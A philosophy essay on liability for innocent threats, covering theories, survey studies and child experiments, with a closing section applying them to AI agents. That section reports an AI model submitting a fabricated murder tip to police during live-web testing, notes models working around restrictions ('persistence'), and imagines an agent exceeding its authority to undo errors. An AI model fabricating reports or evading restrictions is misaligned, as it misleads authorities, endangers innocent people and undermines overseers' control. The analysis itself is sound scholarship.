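A villain has tied you to a bomb and secretly rigged a stranger's phone to set it off. The stranger, Caller, has typed in a number and is about to press the button. You can't warn him, but you have a weapon. On the causal account, Caller is liable to defensive force because, unless he is stopped, he will kill you without any right to do so. He isn't liable on Ferzan's account, because he isn't blameworthy, or on Quong's, because making a phone call doesn't treat anyone as lacking rights.

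This case changed McMahan's mind. He used to think that anyone who caused harm by a voluntary act was responsible for it to some degree. He now thinks that Caller is no more responsible than Falling Person, because responsibility also requires that the person could have foreseen the danger. Driving is a type of activity that we know can kill people, unlike pressing a button on a phone.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Driver and Caller differ only in degree. Someone might have rigged a phone, just as a well-kept car might swerve. Suppose a careful drive has a one in ten million chance of killing a stranger and a phone call has a one in ten billion chance. On these invented figures, a thousand calls impose about as much risk as one drive. It is hard to believe that someone who makes all thousand calls keeps her full right to life while someone who drives once to the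 shop can lose hers.

McMahan avoids setting a threshold by asking whether an act belongs to a risky type. But one act belongs to many types, and Ana's step is as hard to classify here as it is under Perry's foreseeability condition. If liability rises gradually with risk, how the act is described matters less. Caller could then be liable to hardly more harm than a bystander, Ana to somewhat more, and Driver to still more, without any of them being liable to be killed.

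### Mistaken Homeowner

A homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from a nearby prison. On a stormy night, the murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask to use her phone. She takes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin has done nothing to lose his right to life.

Homeowner is not liable on Ferzan's account, since she is not to blame. Thomson's account makes her liable because she will violate the twin's right unless she is stopped. McMahan also holds her liable, because she is responsible for choosing to use lethal force on someone who turns out to be innocent. Quong holds her liable because she could permissibly shoot only if the twin had lost his right not to be shot, so she is treating him as if he lacked a right that he has.

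These verdicts apply only if the twin needs to use force. If he can save himself by stepping aside and shoots her anyway, he seems to wrong her. McMahan says this is because people are liable only to necessary harm. Quong and Joanna Firth say that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right that others not seriously harm them when they can easily avoid doing so. On either explanation, Cai should try persuasion and threats before he touches Ana.

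Homeowner fits awkwardly with the idea that liable people lose a gamble, because gamblers can usually decline to bet. Suppose that the escaped man is a notorious killer of children and the homeowner's child is asleep upstairs. On her evidence, she is required to shoot, and it seems unfair for her to lose her right to life by doing what she had every reason to think was her duty. Quong denies that the requirement protects her from liability, a position that is easier for him to hold because his account doesn't depend on gambling.

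David Clark (2026) makes three objections to Quong's account. Quong holds people liable for mistakes about whether others have rights, but Clark thinks mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone can matter too. Suppose a worker is about to blow up a building that she reasonably but wrongly believes is empty. She has made no mistake about the rights of the person inside, yet that person seems to have much the same complaint against her as the twin has against Homeowner. Ana also made a mistake about danger, so if Clark is right, she can't escape liability simply by pointing out that she never denied Ben's rights.

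Clark also considers people who wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose someone turns a trolley towards one person because she mistakes five dummies on the other track for people. She accepts that the one person has a right not to be killed, but thinks the five lives outweigh it. Quong's account therefore seems to exempt her, even though she is about to kill an innocent person on purpose and will save nobody.

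Clark's remaining objection is that the most plausible reading of treating someone "as if" he lacks rights supports Thomson's causal account. There is some reason to agree, since Quong's account doesn't require Homeowner to be at fault or to believe anything disrespectful. If a person can innocently treat someone as lacking rights without thinking that he lacks them, it is less clear why running him over doesn't count as treating him that way. Quong can answer that only Homeowner's permission to act depends on a false assumption about rights. That distinguishes her from Driver, but the case of the worker at the empty building is still a problem for Quong.

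The table shows whether each person is liable to be killed. Some verdicts under the causal account come from applying Thomson's reasoning to cases she does not discuss.

| Person | Causal account (Thomson) | Responsibility account (Otsuka, McMahan) | Culpability account (Ferzan) | Moral status account (Quong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling Person | liable | not liable | not liable | not liable |
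| Conscientious Driver | liable | liable | not liable | not liable |
| Caller | liable | not liable | not liable | not liable |
| Homeowner | liable | liable | not liable | liable |

All four accounts assume that people can be liable only for threatening to violate someone's rights. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich reject this in *In defense of no one* (2025). They require only that the person be about to act impermissibly overall, so someone could be liable for attacking an animal even if animals have no rights. Falling Person would not be liable on this view, since she isn't acting.

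### A permission to favour oneself

If Falling Person isn't liable, those who still think that Victim may kill her need another justification. Quong thinks that Victim has an agent-relative permission, which lets him give special weight to his own life because it is his. We already accept something like this when we say that a bystander may keep his leg rather than lose it to save a stranger. Shelly Kagan observed that it is hard to see why the extra weight should count when we refuse to help but not when we harm someone. He meant this as an objection to such permissions, but Quong and others accept that the weight counts in both cases.

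Thomson argues that a permission of this kind would allow too much. If villains locked you in a dungeon with a baby and no food, it would be wrong to eat the baby to survive. Someone might limit the permission to killing people who would otherwise kill you, but Thomson sees no reason for that limit if the permission exists because your life is at stake. Quong proposes further principles to protect bystanders, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of his verdicts still conflict with common intuitions.

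Quong also doesn't extend the permission to everyone who might help. He allows people to favour those close to them as well as themselves, so Victim's wife might be allowed to shoot Falling Person when a stranger could not. Thomson objects that a man might then lose his defence because nobody loved him. She thinks that if Victim may kill someone, a third party may normally do so on his behalf. Lazar counts our duties to people close to us when deciding what is the lesser evil in defending them.

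The most important point for Ana is that the permission doesn't depend on any duty. If Victim may kill Falling Person only because he may put himself first, it doesn't follow that she owes him her life, or even a finger. So we can't infer from the common intuition about the ray gun that innocent creators of threats have demanding duties. Ben's permission to favour himself also wouldn't entitle Cai, a stranger, to drag Ana into the stream. Cai may do that only if Ana has an enforceable duty.

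### Partial liability

Tadros thinks that Driver is liable to some harm but not to death, and that the rest of the harm may be justifiable as the lesser evil. Saba Bazargan also defends a combined justification for killing minimally responsible threats. This justification requires two judgments of proportionality, which McMahan calls narrow and wide. Narrow proportionality limits the harm a person is liable to, and wide proportionality limits the harm we may do to someone who keeps her right against it.

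On the invented scale used earlier, death counts as 100. Driver's limit was 60 when she could certainly save a life, so killing her would impose 40 more than she is liable to bear. Suppose such extra harm is the lesser evil only if it prevents at least twice as much harm. Saving Pedestrian prevents 100, which is more than twice 40, so Pedestrian may kill Driver. Falling Person's limit was 40, which leaves 60 to justify. Since 100 is less than twice 60, Victim may not kill her. If preventing one and a half times as much harm were enough, he could. Tadros has offered an argument of this kind for killing some non-responsible threats.

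The combined view can also explain why the number of drivers matters. If ten careful drivers were each about to hit Pedestrian, and each were fully liable to be killed, she could apparently kill all ten to save herself, which many people find hard to accept. On the combined view, killing even two drivers would impose a total of 80 beyond their limits, too much to justify by saving one life.

It is less clear that we may count the benefit in this way. The value of saving Pedestrian's life already helped to set Driver's limit at 60, and the calculation uses all of it again to justify the other 40. If the first 60 units of harm to Driver used up 60 units of the benefit, we would be imposing 40 to prevent 40, which is not a lesser evil. A defender could say that harm within the limit doesn't need to be outweighed, because Driver has no right against it. But then small changes in the limit or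 the required ratio can determine whether we may kill her.

Even so, the view implies that if Pedestrian kills Driver, she infringes a right that Driver still partly has, so Driver's family might have a claim to compensation. That seems a better response to a careful driver's death than concluding, as full liability does, that nobody wronged her.

A person's duty can also affect where we may redirect a danger. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros returns to the man who innocently built the plane that is about to kill you. He need not jump in front of you, so you may not pull him in front of you as a shield. But Tadros thinks you may deflect the plane, even if it will then kill him. You could not deflect a falling boulder onto a stranger to save yourself. Normally we should redirect a danger only if doing so does more good than harm, but the builder's greater duty to avert this threat removes that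 restriction. So if Ben could knock the rolling rock aside with his walking pole, he might be allowed to send it towards Ana, even if it would kill her, but not towards Cai.

### Fighting back

May the innocent creator of a threat fight back against someone who is about to kill her? Thomson imagines that the villain in the truck shoots you before you can blow him up, then tells the judge that he acted in self-defence. She calls this plea "a bad joke", because he had lost his right that you not kill him. She thinks the drugged driver and the fat man have lost theirs too. On the causal account, Falling Person may not fire back even if she has a ray gun. This is hard to accept, since she would have to let someone kill her because the wind made her fall. Thomson replies that people who think she may fight back should also doubt that Victim may kill her.

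McMahan similarly denies that people may resist a harm to which they are liable, so on his view Driver and Homeowner may not fight back. Falling Person and Caller keep their rights and presumably may defend themselves. But if Caller learned why you were aiming at him, he could put down the phone, and he would no longer be innocent if he pressed the button anyway.

Tadros cites Ferzan for the view that Driver and Pedestrian may attack each other, since neither is liable. Quong's agent-relative permission leads to the same result for Falling Person, Driver and Caller, because each of them may put their own life first, and so may the person they endanger. Homeowner is the exception for Quong because she is liable. Some philosophers dislike a morality that permits two people to try to kill each other, but when both are innocent this may be less troubling than requiring one of them to give in.

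The answer is less certain if killing Driver is partly a lesser evil, because philosophers disagree about whether the victim of a lesser evil may resist. Imagine that the workman on the side track has a grenade and can kill the engineer before she turns the trolley towards him. Many people think he may. McMahan has argued that he may only stop her harmlessly, for example by jamming the switch. Frowe thinks he may not do even that, because morality usually requires the engineer to save the five and so can't also permit the workman to prevent her. If Frowe is right, Driver might have to let Pedestrian kill her even though she is only partly liable.

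A person may be allowed to resist a greater harm but not a lesser one. If Ana has an enforceable duty to give up a finger for Ben, she may not fight Cai when he enforces it. But if Cai tries to hold her under the water so that Ben can climb out over her body, she may fight him off, unless her duty extends to dying or killing her is justified in some other way.

The duty can be demanding even if the people who owe it may not be killed. Ferzan can deny that Driver is liable to be killed and still say that Driver must steer into a wall and break her leg. Thomson says her account easily explains Kamm's view that the falling man must bear more than a bystander, because he will otherwise violate your right. Tadros's appeal to the burdens of our own bodies explains it equally well, without implying that you may kill him. So people who reject every "liable" in the table can still believe that Cai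 may drag Ana to the stream and make her lift until she loses a finger, provided that he lets her go if the only way left to free Ben would drown her.

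## Comparing the verdicts with what people ordinarily judge

Most of these arguments start from verdicts about cases. Tadros judges that the falling man must give up a leg, and looks for a principle that explains this judgment. McMahan doesn't share the judgment and defends a different principle. Writers also appeal to what "many people" think, for instance about vaporising Falling Person, but they seldom report data on how many people think it.

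Researchers can check such claims with a survey. They can also change only one detail of a story and see whether the answers change, which is hard to do by introspection once we know which answer would support our theory. A survey can't settle who is right, because most people may be mistaken about what Ana owes Ben. But some arguments about faultless harm depend on what people believe. Holmes objected to making careful people pay because he thought it was "offending the sense of justice", and researchers can ask people whether it offends theirs.

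Law teachers have reason to doubt that everyone objects to making people pay for harm they cause without fault. In *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts case of 1850, a man who was using a stick to separate two fighting dogs stepped backwards and accidentally hit the man behind him in the eye. The court held that he owed nothing unless he was at fault. Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (2014) report in *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* that many first-year law students want him to pay anyway. They ran four studies to find out how common this reaction is and what it depends on.

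### Who pays after a careful accident

The first study had 84 participants, mostly undergraduates. They read about Gregory Pilling, who makes carpet glue in a rented garage. A toxic chemical escapes, and a man who lives nearby has a stroke. Everyone read one version in which Pilling was careless and another in which a part failed through no fault of his. The garage stood among homes for some participants and among factories for others. They could make Pilling pay all the medical costs or none.

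Participants on average rated even the careful Pilling about halfway between innocent and negligent, so some may have made him pay because they suspected he was at fault. The second study, with 76 participants, used a plainer accident. Philip Blair, who owns a construction company, is driving his well-kept pickup truck when a small spike in the road bursts a tyre. In one version the truck hits a cyclist, and in the other toxic solvents spill from the truck onto the cyclist. The cyclist recovers fully but has a medical bill of about $15,000, and participants could make Blair and his company pay all of it, part of it or none.

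In the third study, the researchers tried to remove every usual reason for strict liability. Blair was either driving the truck or riding a bicycle, and he was either working or on his own time. A cyclist who hits another cyclist imposes no greater risk on the other than he faces himself. The researchers ran this study once with 198 people who each judged both vehicles, and again with 256 adults who each read only one story. The fourth study had 235 participants and added a case in which a railway tank car leaks a toxic chemical even though its valve passed inspection that day.

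The table gives the percentage of participants who made the careful injurer pay, and the average share of the bill they awarded. Where there are two figures, the second comes from the repeat of the third study.

| Study | Careful injurer | Pays nothing | Pays some or all | Average share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glue maker among homes | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | Glue maker among factories | 39% | 61% | 61% |
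| 2 | Truck spills solvents | 17% | 83% | 61% |
| 2 | Truck hits cyclist | 29% | 71% | 47% |
| 3 | Truck, on business | 37%, 32% | 63%, 68% | 46%, 51% |
| 3 | Truck, own time | 47%, 41% | 53%, 59% | 30%, 38% |
| 3 | Bicycle, on business | 48%, 55% | 52%, 45% | 33%, 28% |
| 3 | Bicycle, own time | 61%, 61% | 39%, 39% | 20%, 20% |
| 4 | Railway tank car | 17% | 83% | 71% |
| 4 | Truck, on business | 57% | 43% | 37% |
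| 4 | Truck, own time | 42% | 58% | 35% |
| 4 | Bicycle, own time | 54% | 46% | 26% |

The case of the cyclist on his own time is the closest to Ana's, since hikers endanger one another about equally. Each time, most participants made him pay nothing. Most of the others made him pay only part of the cost, and in the fourth study 11 per cent made him pay all of it. If people think about loose stones as they think about burst tyres, most would not make Ana pay for the injury to Ben's leg, but a large minority would make her pay something.

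Participants clearly cared whether the risk was reciprocal. In both versions of the third study, they made the truck driver pay more often than the cyclist. The effect of acting for a business was less consistent. It was clear in the first version of the third study, but in the repeat it could have been chance, and in the fourth study people made the company's driver pay no more often than the private one. Some of the effect may also come from suspicion of corporations. Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, told some people that a corporation had harmed its workers and others that an individual had done the same thing. People judged the corporation more reckless and more morally wrong.

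The dangerous chemicals also made people more suspicious of the railway. In the fourth study, 41 per cent thought it was less than completely innocent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the drivers and the cyclist. But suspicion doesn't explain the whole result, because 62 per cent of those who called the railway completely innocent and had received no legal instructions still made it pay something.

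In an earlier study, *Doing Wrong Without Creating Harm*, Darley, Solan and colleagues (2010) also found that people often held someone liable for creating a risk even when that person had not been negligent, as a majority did in a story about a toxic spill. Participants awarded compensation according to whether harm occurred, and punishment according to whether the person had been negligent or reckless. When harm might still occur, they preferred to have money set aside that the victim would receive only if it did. This preference is close to Adams's idea of owning a risk.

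### Which theories the answers fit

In the third study, the researchers asked people who had made Blair pay to choose their reasons from a list. In the original version, 74 per cent chose the statement that he had caused the accident although he wasn't careless, and 84 per cent did in the repeat. Nearly half chose the statement that the injured cyclist had done nothing wrong. Very few said that Blair had been negligent or could better afford the bill. About nine in ten of those who made him pay nothing said that he had done nothing wrong. The list may have suggested reasons people hadn't thought of, but they could tick several or write their own.

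The first group's answers resemble Epstein's view, but he would make the careful cyclist pay the whole bill, and few participants did. Fletcher's principle of non-reciprocal risk predicts the difference between the truck and the bicycle, which is why Sanders and colleagues think that perhaps a majority of their participants reason as he does. But the principle doesn't predict that 39 per cent would make one cyclist pay another, or that about the same proportion would not make the truck driver pay.

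The results are most awkward for writers who think that only wrongdoing can create a duty to compensate, if they also claim to describe what ordinary people believe. Weinrib could say that some activities are so dangerous that nobody can carry them out carefully enough, which might cover the tank car but not the bicycle. A better reply is that people who split the cyclist's bill want something like insurance and aren't judging what one person owes another. Sanders and colleagues draw this comparison themselves.

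Partial payment also fits Slavny's view that an innocent person must pay only as much as she would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm. If the bill grows, Blair's payment should stop rising at some point on Slavny's view, while people who want to split the loss should keep charging him the same fraction. Every road accident bill in these studies was about $15,000, so the answers can't show which idea people had in mind.

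We also don't know how firmly they held their views. Half the participants in the fourth study imagined being jurors and read that American courts make people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The proportion who made the cyclist pay anything fell from 46 to 7 per cent, and the proportion for the railway from 83 to 44 per cent. Everyone later rated which rule they preferred, from 1 for strict liability to 7 for negligence, and the average was 4.9 among the jurors and 4.4 among the rest. The instruction changed the verdicts far more than the preferences, so many of the jurors seem to have put their own opinion aside.

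All of this concerns who pays afterwards. Someone who would have the cyclist pay nothing may still think that he has to stop, call an ambulance and stay until it comes.

### Children who cause an accident

Experiments with small children come closer to the question of who should help. In *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (2016), Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. The children played with a marble run beside a block tower that an adult said she had worked hard to build. According to The Atlantic's *When Guilt Is Good*, the game was rigged so that a marble knocked down part of the tower, and the adult then said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice. Either the child or another adult seemed to have caused the accident. In two other conditions, the same thing happened but harmed nobody.

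The three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. The two-year-olds did more whenever someone had been harmed, whether or not they had caused it. So the older children behaved as if Ana had more reason to help than Cai, and the younger ones as if both had the same reason.

A second experiment separated wanting someone to get help from wanting to be the one who gives it. In *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) tested 64 children of each age with a toy train that carried coloured water. Either the child or an adult pressed the button that started the train, which fell over and spilled the water on another person's side of the game. Then either the child handed the victim a paper towel, or a different adult snatched the towel as the child reached for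 it and handed it over instead. The researchers measured how much each child's pupils had widened since the start, as a sign of arousal.

The pupils of three-year-olds who had caused the spill widened by about 7 per cent when someone else helped, but by only 1 per cent when the children helped. For children who had only watched the accident, the figures were 3 and 2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern, though the evidence for it was slightly weaker. Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, concludes that bystanders mainly want the victim to get help, while children who have caused the harm also want to give that help themselves.

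These findings are some evidence that people distinguish Ana from Cai even when either could free Ben without any sacrifice. They are weaker evidence about faultless harm, because the children may have felt guilty only because they thought they had been careless. When the train fell over, the victim told the child, "You hit the button too hard", and the researchers did not explain until after the game that the track was broken and nobody was at fault. In the other game, the adult had asked the children not to damage the tower. Williams's lorry driver, by contrast, feels agent-regret although he knows he was not careless.

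It would be useful to explain this before offering the towel. If the children still minded someone else helping, we could be more confident that causing the spill mattered to them apart from any blame. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* gives a reason to expect that adults would still mind, arguing that the remark "it was just an accident" can play down a person's role as an agent.

Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, add that most work of this kind has used children from Western countries. In one exception, Chinese children aged five or six apologised and helped to repair harm done by members of their own group. This fits Adams's view that we can be responsible for what we didn't do. But in another experiment, which Vaish describes, five-year-olds accepted more responsibility for damage done by their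 own group without doing more to repair it.

### How much the helper gives up

In the train game, children who had caused the spill were no quicker to offer the towel than those who had watched. Three-year-olds took 13.5 seconds on average the first time if they had caused it and 11.1 seconds if they hadn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Nearly every child helped. We would expect this when helping is so easy, because everyone already has a duty of easy rescue.

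Nikolić and Hepach describe a study of children aged six to ten that offers the closest example of a significant sacrifice. Children who believed they had upset another child were more likely to give that child some of their stickers and write a note than children who did not. Giving up stickers is a real loss to a six-year-old, but a much smaller one than losing a finger. None of the adults in Blair and Pilling's studies had to say what they should risk to save somebody.

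To estimate *k* for creators and bystanders, researchers could ask one group what Ana must accept to free Ben and another group what Cai must accept. The possible sacrifices would increase from wet boots to a broken wrist, a lost finger and a lost hand. If both groups required the same sacrifice, their judgments would match Otsuka and McMahan's view, at least about hikers. If people required much more of Ana than of Cai, their judgments would match Tadros's view. A third group could read that Ana had fainted against the rock, to test whether her careful step affects people's judgments.

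### Force against innocent people

In 1989, Alicke and Davis tested a story much like Mistaken Homeowner. As Nobes et al. (2023) retell it, a man named Garmess, whose wife and daughter are away, realises that someone is in the house. He fetches his gun, opens his daughter's door, sees a shadow move and fires, killing Lawrence Drake. When Drake was a burglar, participants rated Garmess's blame at 3.61 out of 10 and the punishment he deserved at 2.53. When Drake was an innocent family friend, the ratings were 5.78 and 4.53.

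Garmess had the same evidence in both stories, so if fault depends on the evidence, he was no more at fault in one than in the other. Participants may have decided, once they knew who Drake was, that Garmess should have checked. Or they may have blamed him for killing someone who had a right not to be shot. In that case, they treated an act that was wrong given the facts, whatever his evidence, as if it deserved punishment. Thomson and McMahan would reject that, even though both hold Homeowner liable. The ratings also don't measure whether Drake could permissibly have shot first, which is what the four accounts of liability disagree about.

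Conway et al. (2024), in *Fair to Kill One to Save Five*, asked 1,116 people in four studies about sacrificing one person to save a group, and found that they objected less to harming a guilty person than an innocent one. This doesn't clearly support the responsibility and culpability accounts, on which guilt makes a person liable only if it concerns the threat that others are trying to avert. Participants may instead have been judging what the person deserved. Nobody is guilty in Falling Person's case or in Conscientious Driver's, so we can't infer from these answers whether most people would allow Victim or Pedestrian to kill.

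Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to what someone knew or intended varies with their culture, with time pressure, and with whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. So American students who excuse Caller because he couldn't have known about the bomb may be giving his ignorance more weight than people elsewhere would.

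## Applying the tests to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as opening web pages, sending messages and filling in forms. Like Ana, it can endanger someone while doing something permissible. We can ask the same questions about it, though some may have no answer when the creator of the threat isn't a person.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model on live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone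 matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description, and the model had seen nobody.

The message went to spam, and no detective acted on it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the message in test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

### Who sent the tip

A false sighting can send detectives after an innocent person or raise a grieving family's hopes. Without the model, the police would never have received this tip, so on Steel's presence test the model created the threat. But Steel's test involves imagining a person's body and resources absent, and the model has neither. It ran on computers and an internet connection that Anthropic had arranged, and without those the police would not have received the tip either. The test therefore identifies both the model and the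 company as creators of the threat, just as it identifies both a dog that bites and the owner who let it loose.

Anthropic's staff had tried to put up some barriers by telling the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't ruled out filling in forms. They also chose to run the test on live pages. In Barry's terms, this is closer to pushing the cart than to removing a rock from its path.

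A model that deals with people all day must have far more untraceable effects than the shopper in the paralysis argument. But the tip's effect is traceable, because on any sensible description of the act, inventing a witness makes a misdirected murder inquiry more likely.

### Sound mind, control and awareness

Otsuka's conditions for responsibility are soundness of mind, control and awareness of danger. He was writing about people, so we have to work out what each condition would require of a program.

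The drugged truck driver isn't of sound mind, because the drug stops him from responding to reasons he would normally respond to. A program may have no earlier, healthier self to compare it with, so we could instead ask whether it reliably treats danger to a person as a reason to stop, even if that leaves its task unfinished. Anthropic's models don't always stop when they should. Fortune quotes the company as saying that most of the incidents it disclosed alongside the tip were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. But people also cut corners under pressure, and we don't usually conclude that they are of unsound mind.

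Being in control can't require that nobody else could have intervened, since someone could have intervened with Ana too. A better test is whether the act depended on how the program processed its situation, so that different information would have led it to act differently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same page might lead to a false tip in one run and a harmless summary in another. The randomness only selects among responses that the model's training has made likely, which distinguishes the false tip from Persson's twitching finger, just as we don't treat a person's lies as involuntary because he lies only occasionally.

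Awareness is harder to establish. The model must have recognized that a real detective might read its message. It had enough information to work this out, but it may have treated the page as practice material because its task was to invent examples.

Perry's later view requires only that a person have the capacity to foresee the outcome and the ability and opportunity to avoid it. Researchers could test the capacity by showing the model the same page and asking what might happen if someone submitted an invented sighting. If it answered correctly, it would have the capacity, even if it never considered the question during the original run. It could also have avoided the danger by choosing another task. So a model could meet Perry's conditions without meeting Otsuka's.

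We can use Perry's conditions to decide which outcomes a moral agent is responsible for, but not to show that something is a moral agent. A chess program can foresee and avoid losing its queen, yet nobody thinks it owes its opponent anything.

### Was anyone at fault?

A person who made up a sighting in a murder case would plainly be at fault. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists, among its categories of unintended action, a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". This doesn't settle whether the model was at fault, because Ana also did something that, on the facts, she should not have done.

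The best argument for calling the model faultless is that it took the form for part of an exercise. People who test a website often type in an invented name and address, and we don't call them liars. But the page concerned a real killing, and a careful person who wasn't sure whether the form worked would have left it alone. To decide between these views, we would need to know what the model had registered about the page, and the tip's wording doesn't show this.

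It is also unclear whether the testers were at fault. Someone who sends a program to random web pages can expect it to find forms, some of which real people read. Few testers would have predicted a false murder tip. As with Ana's rock, the answer depends on how specific a danger has to be to count as foreseeable, though the testers had much more time than Ana to think about the risks.

### A stone, a falling person or a driver

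If an AI agent is like McMahan's boulder, it owes nobody anything, and people can concentrate on stopping it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one way to do so, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. But an instruction not to submit forms would probably have stopped the model, whereas no instruction can stop a boulder. Responding to instructions isn't enough to make the model a moral agent, since a shout can turn a tiger away and tigers aren't moral agents.

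Falling Person has rights but can't control her fall. An AI agent would resemble her if it had interests that mattered morally and posed a threat it couldn't prevent, for example because someone had taken it over. Destroying it would then need a justification that smashing a boulder doesn't. Whether any current system has such interests is a separate dispute. Even if Haiku has them, the Philadelphia case is a poor match, because nobody had taken the model over and it could have done something else with the page.

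Conscientious Driver chose to take her car out, knowing that cars sometimes kill. Anthropic, not Haiku, chose to put the model on the internet, so the company looks more like Driver and the model more like her car. Unlike a car, however, the model can write a witness statement. If it counts as acting at all, it may be more like a chauffeur, who doesn't decide where to go but has to answer for how he drives.

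The same program may call for different comparisons in different incidents. The program might be like a stone when its hardware fails, and something like a chauffeur when it chooses among several tasks.

### Owing a duty and behaving as if one did

Suppose a delivery robot, instead of Ana, dislodges the rock that pins Ben in the stream. We could claim that the robot owes Ben a rescue, or that its makers should design it to behave as if it did. The claim about design can be true even if the robot has no duties, just as engineers should design lift doors to open when someone's hand is in the way.

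Several grounds for Ana's duty support only the claim about design. The robot doesn't benefit from the hikers' exchange of risks, since it can't drown. But the people who walk below it would be safer if it freed anyone it trapped, which is a reason for its makers to give it that rule or for a legislature to require it. And if people come to count on robots to deal with the stones the robots dislodge, as Adams thinks people count on one another, the company that invited them to do so is responsible.

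The argument from the body, which Tadros and Woollard both use, applies least well. Ana partly loses her protection from other people's needs by causing the danger. A robot without interests of its own never had that protection, so its owner may send it into the stream whether or not it moved the rock. If another robot were nearby, this argument would give us no reason to send the one that moved the rock instead.

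Gardner's continuity thesis and Tannenbaum's appeal to the aims that everyone ought to have could support the claim that the robot itself has a duty, but only if the robot already had its own reason, before the rock moved, not to hurt Ben. Designing the robot to act as if it had such a reason doesn't give it one.

It is also hard to say what counts as the robot's own act, because many copies of one model can run at once. If each copy had to undo the harm any copy had caused, its responsibilities would be enormous. If it had to deal only with harm from its current task, its responsibility would end with the task, before harm like the Philadelphia tip, which came to light more than two months after the test, could be discovered. The theories of Ana's duty never had to address this because a person has one body and one memory.

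### What developers ask of their models

Developers have their own reason to treat harm that a model causes differently from harm that it could prevent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing them from causing serious harm as one aim. But OpenAI has also explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in an order of priority. For example, a model asked to book a train should avoid injuring anyone while doing so, but it isn't supposed to look for strangers to rescue.

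This resembles the difference between Ana and Cai, but the reasons differ. Cai may refuse some sacrifices because his body is his own, while the model should hold back because people, not the model, ought to decide what it works on.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Foreseeability matters here much as it does in Perry's theory. By this standard, a model does not fail by causing an accident that nobody could have foreseen. But once it notices the accident, it can foresee that someone could be hurt if it does nothing. Instructions rarely cover that moment, and OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and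 beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. A model that followed this rule could not treat a police website as practice material merely because the task looked like an exercise. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects. This matters in the case of the false tip, because sending the message was the task itself, not a side effect of it.

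Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override another principle, on controlling and communicating side effects. Users still can't waive the firm boundaries, but the change shows how a design rule can differ from a duty to the person in danger. If Ana owes Ben a rescue, her employer can't release her from it, because the claim is Ben's.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model with the right character might make up for its accidents in the same spirit as Wolf's guest, who offers to replace the vase. We could be glad of that without thinking that anyone had a claim to it.

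### What the correction would cost

At the time, the model could have sent another message saying that the sighting was invented. The rule *c* ≤ *k* × *p* × *h* would easily have required this, because the correction would have taken almost no effort, though *p* might have been low because the second message could have ended up in spam too.

The rule is much less helpful when putting things right requires large sacrifices. If a program has no interests, it loses nothing by acting, so *c* is always zero and it must do anything that might help. But other people would bear the losses. The model might break into the police department's records to remove its tip, or spend its user's money on trying to reach a detective. The poisoner may not drive over a stranger to save the people she has poisoned, and an AI agent likewise shouldn't endanger others or exceed its authority to undo its own mistakes.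 When we design an agent, we should ask how much of other people's money it may spend and how far it may risk their safety, and we can't get that from *k*. For most accidents, it should probably stop, tell a person and reverse only what it has permission to reverse.

Anthropic's staff could most easily withdraw the tip, since once they had found it, they only had to make a phone call. Anyone who came across such a log would have had to make that call, so a special duty isn't needed to explain why the staff should. The special duty matters more for the ten weeks before that. A company that sends a model onto live websites plausibly has to check what the model did there, whereas a stranger needn't search for other people's false tips. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for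 its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Too few people responsible, or too many

Some philosophers worry that AI will create responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody had enough control or foresight to be morally responsible for it. Maximilian Kiener thinks the problem is the opposite. His *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) begins with what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims that are individually plausible but inconsistent together, and resolves it with the idea of strict moral answerability.

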